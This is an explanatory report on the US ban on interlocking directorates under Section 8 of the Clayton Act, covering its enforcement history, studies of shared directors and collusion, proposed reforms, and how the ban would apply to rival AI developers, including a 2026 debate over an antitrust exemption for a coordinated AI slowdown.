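An adviser or founder who carried messages between two labs could expose both to a claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because rivals can make an illegal agreement through an intermediary. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books, largely by dealing with each of them in turn. But a plaintiff would have to show that the labs had a common plan, and an adviser's knowledge of what both intend to release next year does not by itself amount to an agreement between them.

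## How has the ban been enforced, and what happens to those who break it?

The government has rarely enforced Section 8. When it objects to a shared director, the director usually resigns and the matter ends without a fine or a judgment. The DOJ became much more active in 2022, and some enforcement has continued in the second Trump administration. But the largest study of company boards found thousands of links between competitors, far more than the government has ever challenged.

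### A century of light enforcement

The government brought fewer than 25 cases in the ban's first fifty years, according to a count that Miles and colleagues cite. They quote a lawyer who in 1976 described the record as "a few bursts of mild activity" followed by "long periods of benign neglect".

One burst of enforcement came around 1950, when the DOJ sued over Sidney Weinberg's seats at Sears and Goodrich and John Hancock's seats at three pairs of retailers. Another came in the 1970s, when the DOJ brought cases against Cleveland Trust and the banks and insurers, and the FTC pursued TRW. The FTC's 2023 order against Quantum and EQT was its first such case in 40 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025).

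The best-known episode from the years of little enforcement never led to a case. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in August 2006, two years before the first Android phone went on sale. In August 2009 Apple (2009) announced his resignation. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said Google was entering more of Apple's main businesses with Android and Chrome OS, so Schmidt would have to miss even more of each board meeting. The FTC said it had been investigating for some time and would look into the companies' remaining links. Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotech company Genentech, who also sat on both boards, left Google's that October.

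The FTC might have lost if either man had kept his seats and contested the case. Google gave Android away and earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so its competitive sales may well have been below 2 per cent of its total sales. Both men resigned, so nobody had to calculate the figure.

### The campaign that began in 2022

In April 2022 Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's Antitrust Division under President Biden, admitted that its work on Section 8 had "essentially been limited to our merger review process". Officials reviewing a merger might notice that the companies shared a director, but companies that never proposed a merger faced little risk of enforcement. Kanter promised to look for violations in the rest of the economy too.

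That October, seven directors left five boards, according to the Justice Department's *Directors Resign from the Boards of Five Companies*. Three of them represented the private equity firm Thoma Bravo at SolarWinds, a software company, while the firm also had representatives on the board of a rival, Dynatrace. The department thus got Thoma Bravo to give up seats without having to prove in court that the firm itself was a director. Five more directors left four boards in 2023. In April 2024, two directors left the board of the media company Warner Bros. Discovery after the department objected that they also sat on the board of Charter, a cable company.

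The DOJ turned to AI the same month. Andrew Forman, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, told a conference that the department was "on the lookout for AI competitors sharing board members". He argued that acting quickly while an industry is still developing can help competition. Bloomberg's *DOJ Is Scrutinizing Rival AI Companies That Share Board Members* (2024) attributes the enforcers' concern to AI start-ups' heavy dependence on large technology companies for money and computing. The DOJ did not later announce any resignations at frontier AI developers. Microsoft withdrew its observer from OpenAI three months after Forman spoke, but gave a different reason.

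In the campaign's last prominent result, Tencent's two directors left the board of Epic Games in December 2024. Tencent also owns Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, and the DOJ regarded Epic and Riot as competitors (BNN Bloomberg, *Tencent relinquishes Epic Games board seats on antitrust concern*, 2024). Tencent kept its shares in Epic, whereas Quantum had to sell its stake in EQT. How much a company gives up therefore depends partly on what it negotiates and on which other laws the agency can invoke.

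The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in January 2025 that the DOJ, by its own count, had unwound or prevented interlocks at about two dozen companies in three years. That was far more than in previous decades, but still only about eight companies a year.

### The second Trump administration

The effort continued after President Trump returned to office that month. In September 2025 three people resigned from the board of Sevita Health, which provides homes and other services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, after the FTC objected that they were also directors of a competitor, Beacon Specialized Living Services. Daniel Guarnera, head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, urged companies to check for overlaps whenever a private equity firm invests and brings in new directors. The same month, the FTC refused to cancel its order against Quantum.

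Leadership of the DOJ's Antitrust Division has been much less stable. Gail Slater, its first chief in Trump's second term, took a tough approach to enforcement, according to *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026). The law professor Hovenkamp writes in *Antitrust Policy After Trump* (2026) that aggressive lobbying of the White House over a merger between Hewlett Packard and Juniper Networks led to dissatisfaction with her.

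*Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Slater had left by June 2026 and that her temporary replacement, Omeed Assefi, was also planning to go. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, then took direct charge of the division without a formal announcement. Trump chose Adam Candeub, the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, for the permanent job. Several Democratic senators questioned Candeub's independence at his confirmation hearing, and he was still a nominee on 21 September.

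These changes matter because the agencies choose which interlocks to pursue and seldom have to explain why they left one alone. Woodward has defended political appointees' role in antitrust enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. The FTC used to have more protection from the White House, but a Supreme Court decision has left it no more independent than the DOJ, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

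The DOJ's investigation of Andreessen Horowitz began before Woodward took over and was apparently still open in November 2026, so a change of leadership does not necessarily end an inquiry. The outcome is harder to predict. Both of the firm's founders backed Trump in July 2024, and if the DOJ drops the matter, many people will suspect favouritism, even though the firm has some respectable defences. Mark Lemley told Garfinkle that it was "anyone's guess" whether the current administration would try to block DoorDash's purchase of Instacart, and its plans for Section 8 are just as hard to predict.

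### Why so few cases reach a judge

For most of the ban's history, enforcers left companies to check their own boards. The FTC acknowledged in 2017 that it had generally relied on "self-policing". Some lawyers supported this approach. James Halverson, who later defended interlocks before the Senate, argued in 1976 that enforcing Section 8 was not worth the agencies' resources.

Self-policing is hard to supervise when companies do not have to disclose their directors. Miles and colleagues cite an estimate that 87 per cent of American businesses with more than $100 million in yearly revenue are private. Anthropic has had to name its directors in public filings since it sold shares in November 2026, but younger labs such as Safe Superintelligence do not have to.

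Merger reviews help a little with enforcement. In 2025, the FTC issued a form that asked acquiring companies to list any of their directors or officers who held similar positions at other companies in the target's industry. Miles and colleagues point out that the requirement applies only to mergers and misses both directors who join later and investor-level interlocks.

When enforcers find an interlock, the company has little reason to fight, because replacing the director usually costs much less than a lawsuit. Miles and colleagues found no reported decision on the merits since the Oaktree ruling of 2003.

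This suits both sides, but it gives the agencies' theories about observers, investment firms and LLCs more influence than they have earned in court.

The agencies may also find it harder to bring difficult cases. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the Antitrust Division's then chief said in 2026 applicants no longer needed the substantial background the division used to require. Proving that a venture firm controls its partners' votes takes much more skill than spotting an individual interlock.

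### What a violation costs

Section 8 carries no fine or prison sentence. If a director refuses to give up one of her seats, the DOJ can ask a court to remove her, and the FTC can issue its own order after an administrative hearing.

An FTC order can also bind the company after the director has left. In *SCM Corp. v. FTC* (1977), the Second Circuit held that Section 8 applies to corporations as well as to the directors they share, and that the FTC could still consider whether an order was necessary after the director had resigned. Such an order can restrict whom the company elects to its board in future, and the company can owe civil penalties if it disobeys. If the director resigns and there is no order, only the ban the company has already broken prevents it from appointing another shared director.

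The FTC does not always insist on a formal order, although a leading antitrust treatise quoted by Miles and colleagues states that it now does. Baker McKenzie's *US agency scrutiny of interlocking directors sparks board resignations* reports that the FTC filed no complaint in the Sevita case and simply announced that the resignations had resolved its concerns.

Private parties can sue for an injunction or for three times their losses. Such suits are rare, and Miles and colleagues know of none that has won damages. The people with the strongest motive to sue often have not suffered the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

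If OpenAI and Anthropic shared a director and competed less on price as a result, Google would probably gain, because it could charge more for Gemini without losing customers. The customers would lose, but to recover damages they would have to estimate what they would have paid if the companies had not shared a director. If they had evidence that the companies had agreed on prices, they could sue under the Sherman Act and would hardly need Section 8.

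The penalties for collusion are far heavier. A court can fine an individual up to $1 million and imprison them for up to ten years. It can fine a company up to $100 million, or twice the gain from the offence if that is more.

Miles and colleagues argue that the penalties for an interlock are too weak to deter anyone. Suppose two software companies share a director for three years, and her presence helps them avoid a price war that would have cost each company $5 million a year. If the DOJ then discovers the interlock and she resigns, the companies keep the $30 million they saved between them.

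This argument is persuasive for companies that knowingly share a director in order to compete less. It is weaker for companies that make an honest mistake about a rival's new product or sales, because a large fine would be harsh for such a mistake. The present system also carries some risk for a company with something to hide, since investigators can demand its internal documents and, if those reveal a price-fixing agreement, the company could face a more serious case than one under Section 8.

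### How widely companies ignore the ban

Miles and colleagues tried to measure how common interlocks are across the whole economy, including private companies, which earlier studies had left out. They took PitchBook's data on every company with an office in North America and removed those with no known director or no identified competitor, which left 75,028 companies. They also had records on 454,334 investors and more than 3.8 million people, so they could tell when directors of two rivals worked for the same investment firm.

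PitchBook also supplied the lists of competitors. Its staff research some of these, and others come from an outside company or from search engines, where typing "Uber vs." is likely to bring up Uber's rivals as suggestions. Miles and colleagues counted two companies as competitors if either appeared on the other's list. A start-up and Google would count as a pair if Google was on the start-up's list, even if the start-up was not on Google's.

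The article reports 1,777 individual interlocks, involving 2,309 companies, and 4,632 investor-level interlocks, involving 2,927 companies. The article's introduction gives 2,309 as the number of instances, as does Stanford Law School's *Award-Winning Antitrust Study Finds Competitors Share Directors Far More Often*, but the article's table shows that it is the number of companies. In 44.8 per cent of the individual interlocks, the shared director worked for an investor that had put money into at least one of the two competitors.

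The rates depend heavily on which companies one counts:

| Companies | In an individual interlock | In an investor-level interlock | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75,028 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| The 21,294 with five or more known directors | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Of these, software companies | 10.5% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Of these, semiconductor companies | 12.8% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Of these, companies with revenue | 7.8% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
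| Of these, companies with no revenue yet | 12.9% | 19.4% | 23.2% |

PitchBook's lists of directors are incomplete, especially for small start-ups. The average company in the data has only 3.5 known directors, whereas even small listed companies have about eight. The study must therefore have missed some interlocks, so Miles and colleagues prefer the figures for companies with at least five known directors. But those companies may not be typical, since PitchBook probably has fuller data on large or well-funded ones. The finding that 8.1 per cent of companies share a director with a competitor may therefore not hold for American companies as a whole.

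Other features of the data make violations look more common than they are. PitchBook counts advisory board members and observers as board members, although Section 8 does not clearly cover either. Some of the links are lawful because they are between parent companies and their own subsidiaries. But when Miles and colleagues removed every majority-owned subsidiary, the combined rate fell only from 13.4 to 12.9 per cent.

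The exemptions are a bigger problem because Miles and colleagues had figures for many companies' total revenue but not for their competitive sales, so they could not apply the 2 and 4 per cent tests. Companies with no revenue are generally exempt, so their high rates reflect how often young companies share directors or investors with competitors before the ban begins to apply.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies compete, because PitchBook's list is proprietary. It is probably better than an industry code, since investors use it to identify a company's competitors. But PitchBook did not design it to answer the legal question, and two companies that people often compare in a search engine may sell rather different things.

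The study therefore can't establish how many of the 1,777 individual interlocks are illegal. Even if nine in ten were lawful, about 178 illegal ones would remain, which suggests that the ban is not well followed. By comparison, the DOJ's most active campaign in decades dealt with interlocks at about two dozen companies.

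## Do shared directors harm competition, and should the rule change for AI?

Section 8 forbids rivals from sharing directors, whether or not the sharing does any harm. Several recent studies have found that companies collude more, or charge more, once they share leaders. None of the main studies is about AI developers. The evidence supports the present ban on individual interlocks, but there is less evidence for some of the wider bans that legal scholars have proposed.

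### No-poaching agreements in Silicon Valley

The evidence closest to AI comes from technology companies that agreed not to recruit each other's employees. In February 2005 Steve Jobs asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin to stop recruiting from Apple, and within two weeks the companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees. Dozens of companies made similar agreements before the DOJ sued in 2010. Colluding companies normally hide their agreements, but these lawsuits made public the emails and internal lists that recorded who had agreed with whom.

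*Collusion through Common Leadership*, by Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, used those records to study 43 companies that had at least one such agreement. It checked when each pair of companies, just over 900 pairs in total, shared a director or senior executive between 2000 and 2009. The rate of collusion among pairs with no shared leader was 1.2 per cent. After a pair began to share one, the probability of collusion rose by 11 percentage points, to about 12 per cent. Some articles give 13 per cent because a December 2024 draft of the paper estimated an increase of 12 points.

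The study compares each pair of companies before and after they gained a shared leader, so a lasting feature of the pair, such as making similar products, cannot explain the result. It also controls for anything that made one company more likely to collude in a particular year. *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that these pairs were no more likely than others to collude in the years before they shared a leader. The difference appeared afterwards and peaked in the second year.

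This is strong evidence, but the companies may have shared a leader because they already meant to cooperate. Google's Eric Schmidt joined Apple's board eighteen months after the two companies made their agreement, so his seat cannot have caused it. But Arthur Levinson was a director of both companies in 2005, the year of the agreement, and the court records suggest that such links mattered. In one document, Apple attributed its agreements with the clothing companies Nike and J. Crew to the leaders it shared with them, and Schmidt testified that Google did not want to cold-call employees at its directors' own companies.

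The effect may also be unusually large in this sample. Every company in it had colluded with at least one other, at a time when the government rarely enforced antitrust law over hiring. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the effect is probably smaller in the wider economy today.

AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, much as these companies competed for engineers, so the study is directly relevant to them. But it also shows a weakness in Section 8, which covers only companies that sell competing products. Apple and Nike did not, and competition between a pair's products did not help predict collusion once shared leaders were taken into account. An AI developer and a trading firm that recruit the same mathematicians could lawfully share a director, even though a no-poaching agreement between them would be illegal under the Sherman Act.

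### Prices and profits

In *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions*, Gopalan, Li and Žaldokas (2025) studied a much wider range of companies. They found that a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, rises by 0.8 percentage points after it forms a new board connection with a competitor. For a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, that is an extra $8 million in gross profit a year. Using barcode data on 2.7 million products, they also found that new connections were associated with higher prices, slower product launches and a greater tendency for companies to divide markets between them.

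In a 2022 version of the paper, Gopalan and colleagues reported that the connected companies' closest rivals gained too. This fits weaker competition better than another possible explanation for the higher margins, which is that well-connected directors help companies cut their costs. If two companies raise their prices, their rivals can raise theirs too, whereas a company that cuts its costs usually takes business from its rivals.

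A company may also appoint a competitor's director just when its prospects are improving for other reasons. The researchers therefore looked at connections that a third company created. Suppose a director of one cereal maker sits on the board of an airline, and the airline then appoints a director of a rival cereal maker. The two cereal makers now have an indirect connection that neither chose. Margins rose after such changes too. This is the most convincing part of the study, but Section 8 doesn't forbid these indirect connections. The evidence on people who sit on both competitors' boards depends more on comparing companies that looked similar beforehand.

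### The Italian bank ban

In 2011 Italy unexpectedly banned banks and other financial companies from sharing directors with competitors. *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) used the ban to study how ending these ties affected loan rates. Many Italian companies borrow from several banks at once, so the study could compare the rates that the same company paid to different banks. Banks that had shared directors cut their rates by 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points) relative to other banks, which would save a company €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The effect was larger where the banks that had shared directors had a large combined market share.

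This design separates cause from correlation better than the American studies do, because a new law ended the interlocks at a time the banks did not choose. It still covers only one industry in one country. Ghezzi and Picciau (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Italian Interlocking Ban*, note that studies have reached conflicting conclusions about how well the ban worked. Loans are also fairly standard products, whereas AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, and evidence about interest rates does not show whether a shared director would slow those releases.

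Research on innovation is harder to interpret. One working paper that Miles and colleagues review finds that competitors' products become less alike when their boards overlap, while another finds that companies with overlapping directors copy each other and differentiate their products less. Either effect could be harmful, since companies may avoid each other's markets or pursue the same safe ideas, but the papers don't make clear which to expect from two AI laboratories.

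### What experienced directors contribute

A director who knows an industry well can be valuable to a young company. Yaron Nili argues that people who sit on several boards bring experience, contacts and knowledge that other candidates lack. Ofer Eldar and Jillian Grennan (2023) found that start-ups with venture capitalists on their boards were less likely to fail and more likely to sell shares to the public, especially when those directors also sat on other start-up boards. Their evidence is better than a simple comparison of successful and unsuccessful companies because they used changes in state laws that made it easier for investors to back several companies in one industry.

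But start-ups in the same industry do not necessarily compete, and Miles and colleagues point out that Eldar and Grennan do not show that the start-ups they studied did. A higher company value could also reflect either good advice or weak competition, since investors profit from both. The benefits are most plausible for start-ups that have not yet sold much, and Section 8 usually does not apply to them. OpenAI and Anthropic can attract experienced directors without recruiting them from each other's boards.

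### Proposals to change the rule

Miles and colleagues would require companies to notify the DOJ or FTC before appointing anyone who might create an interlock, and to wait while officials review the appointment, as companies already do for large mergers. They suggest the duty might apply only if one company is above a certain size or both are in highly innovative industries. Under Nili's voluntary version, a company could ask for clearance in advance.

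Compulsory notice would suit AI well because many laboratories are private and do not have to name their directors. But it would miss some interlocks that arise when companies later become competitors. Databricks and Fivetran became competitors long after Andreessen Horowitz invested in them, and SpaceX became an AI developer by buying one. A yearly list of each director's other board seats and main employer would catch such changes and would cost a company with seven directors very little. Notice is the easiest reform to defend because it mostly helps the agencies enforce an existing ban.

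Miles and colleagues also want Section 8 to cover nascent competitors, including companies that have no revenue but could realistically compete later. They worry that a director shared with an established company could steer a start-up away from that company's market or arrange for that company to buy it. Safe Superintelligence is an obvious candidate for this wider rule, as it has raised billions of dollars to build a kind of AI that OpenAI is also pursuing.

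Other AI companies would be harder to classify. A general-purpose model can compete with almost any software, so an OpenAI director could have a "realistic possibility" of a conflict at hundreds of start-ups. Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp's antitrust treatise suggests a narrower rule, which would apply only when a monopolist's director joins the board of a small or nascent rival. That rule would rarely apply in AI today, because several large developers compete and none is clearly a monopolist. Congress could instead set a threshold based on what a company spends on training models it intends to sell. A lawyer could check that spending as easily as revenue, and the threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory before its first sale.

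A rule on nascent competitors would not close a larger gap, the 2 per cent exemption. Amazon and Anthropic could probably have shared a director in 2026 because Amazon's AI sales were such a small part of its total revenue. A dollar cap on the exemption would fix that. If the cap were $500 million, a company with competitive sales of $5 billion could not use the exemption, however large its other businesses were.

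Miles and colleagues want courts to move towards a per se rule for investor-level interlocks. Under that rule, a venture firm that had invested in either of two competitors would violate Section 8 if its partners sat on both boards, and nobody would have to prove that it told them how to vote. In their data, the firm had invested in at least one of the competitors in 77.7 per cent of investor-level interlocks.

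A clear rule would avoid disputes over who controls whom at Andreessen Horowitz, but the evidence of harm is weakest for investor-level interlocks. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly measures how these interlocks affect competition. They rely partly on a study by Gopalan and colleagues, which found that indirect connections raised consumer prices only about a quarter as much as a shared director did. Partners at one firm have closer ties and stronger financial motives than two people who meet on an airline's board, so the effect could well be larger. The rule would also need to cover observers, because a firm could otherwise replace one partner with an observer. The most sensible version would apply once both companies exceed the sales exemptions, which would let investors advise young laboratories and later make them choose between them.

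Waivers would loosen the ban. In *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem*, Lemley and Van Loo cautiously suggest that limited overlaps might be acceptable where few people have the necessary expertise and the market is not concentrated. Nili would go further and enforce the ban only in concentrated industries.

Frontier AI meets the first condition better than the second, because few people understand how to train the largest models but few companies sell them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called competition among the developers of language models "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Such competition is a poor reason for a waiver, because a shared director can do the most damage where there is a lot of competition to lose. A waiver would make more sense for two small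 companies that adapt models for hospitals and have dozens of rivals. Congress would have to authorise it, since an agency's promise not to sue does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

Finally, Miles and colleagues want judges to treat an interlock as evidence of collusion when there are other signs of it. If two AI developers raised their prices together while their costs were falling, a shared director would help show that they had an opportunity to collude. This reform needs no new statute and would expose companies to the much heavier penalties of the Sherman Act.

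### Could rival developers share a safety director?

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic appointed the same safety researcher as a director. She might see a dangerous behaviour in one company's model and warn the other before it released something similar. If both companies had promised to delay a risky model, she could check whether they were keeping their word.

Section 8 would forbid the appointment, because OpenAI and Anthropic meet all its conditions and it makes no exception for good purposes. Limiting her to a safety committee and excluding her from board discussions of prices would not help, because she would still be a director of both companies.

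Safety work is also hard to separate from competition. To judge whether a model is ready, a shared director would need to know what it can do, when the company plans to release it and how much a delay would cost. That information would be very valuable to a rival. The director could also see inside both companies and check whether they were keeping their promises, which would be as useful to a cartel as to a safety agreement.

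Other arrangements have different legal risks:

| Arrangement | Position under Section 8 |
|---|---|
| A chief safety officer whom both boards elect | Illegal, because the ban covers officers as well as directors |
| A director of one company who is a safety observer at the other | Unsettled |
| Two people from one safety charity, each on a different board | Depends on whether the charity controls them |
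| A safety researcher whom both chief executives hire, with no board seat | Outside the wording of the ban |
| An outside body that tests both companies' models | Not covered if its staff are neither directors nor officers |

The charity would be in much the same position as the machinists' union that had representatives on two airlines' boards. It might offer a similar "fire wall" and share only safety findings. However, the union's settlement would not bind a judge in a new case.

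An outside body could do most of what a shared director would do, with much less risk to competition. Each developer could give it access to a model before release, and it could report its findings to that developer's board. It could warn other developers about a danger without telling them when the model would go on sale. Accounting firms already work in a similar way, auditing competitors without sitting on their boards. Government testers could also do this work.

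The Sherman Act would still apply to what the companies did with the results. A shared method for testing whether models help people build weapons is much easier to defend than an agreement that nobody will release a new model before June. Each company could reduce the legal risk by deciding for itself how to respond to the tests, but it might then fear losing customers to a less cautious rival.

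### The 2026 debate over an antitrust exemption

That fear motivates the request for an exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for permission for rivals to coordinate it. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. A company that slows down alone may only lose business to a less careful competitor, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal.

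Developers that agree to slow down together face a real legal risk. On 21 September AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four developers of coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. Companies may lawfully join in asking the government for a new law, but that right does not protect a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

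A good motive might not protect them either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

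Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies work together. He was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. In October the administration made a similar criticism, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is a business advantage that protects a company from competitors.

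Hanley and Rao (2026) share the suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. However, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Ferguson's objection is strong against a broad exemption that lets the companies decide how much to slow down. They could delay expensive improvements, keep their prices up and justify both as caution. But the objection doesn't address the worry that no company can safely slow down alone. Regulation could address that worry without an exemption, because companies that obey the same legal limit don't need to agree with each other to slow down. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an exemption,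 arguing that the major developers have shown that their incentives don't lead them to guard against the risks.

Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Companies can already ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But companies have little general guidance, since the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out.

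In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours (descriptions of conduct they will not challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare has published a similar argument, along with a suggestion that Congress could copy the exemption it wrote for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

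The companies' request, as Reuters and Law360 describe it, concerns a coordinated slowdown and does not mention shared directors. Whether an exemption would affect Section 8 depends on how Congress worded it. An exemption from the Sherman Act alone would leave the ban in place, but one from "the antitrust laws" could affect it, because the law usually defines that phrase to include the Clayton Act. But the cybersecurity law that Lawfare offers as a model protects only particular exchanges of information and assistance. If Congress exempted safety agreements in the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic could discuss a dangerous model but still could not share a director. A broader exemption for any arrangement that promotes AI safety might allow shared directors, so a careful draft would state that Section 8 still applies.
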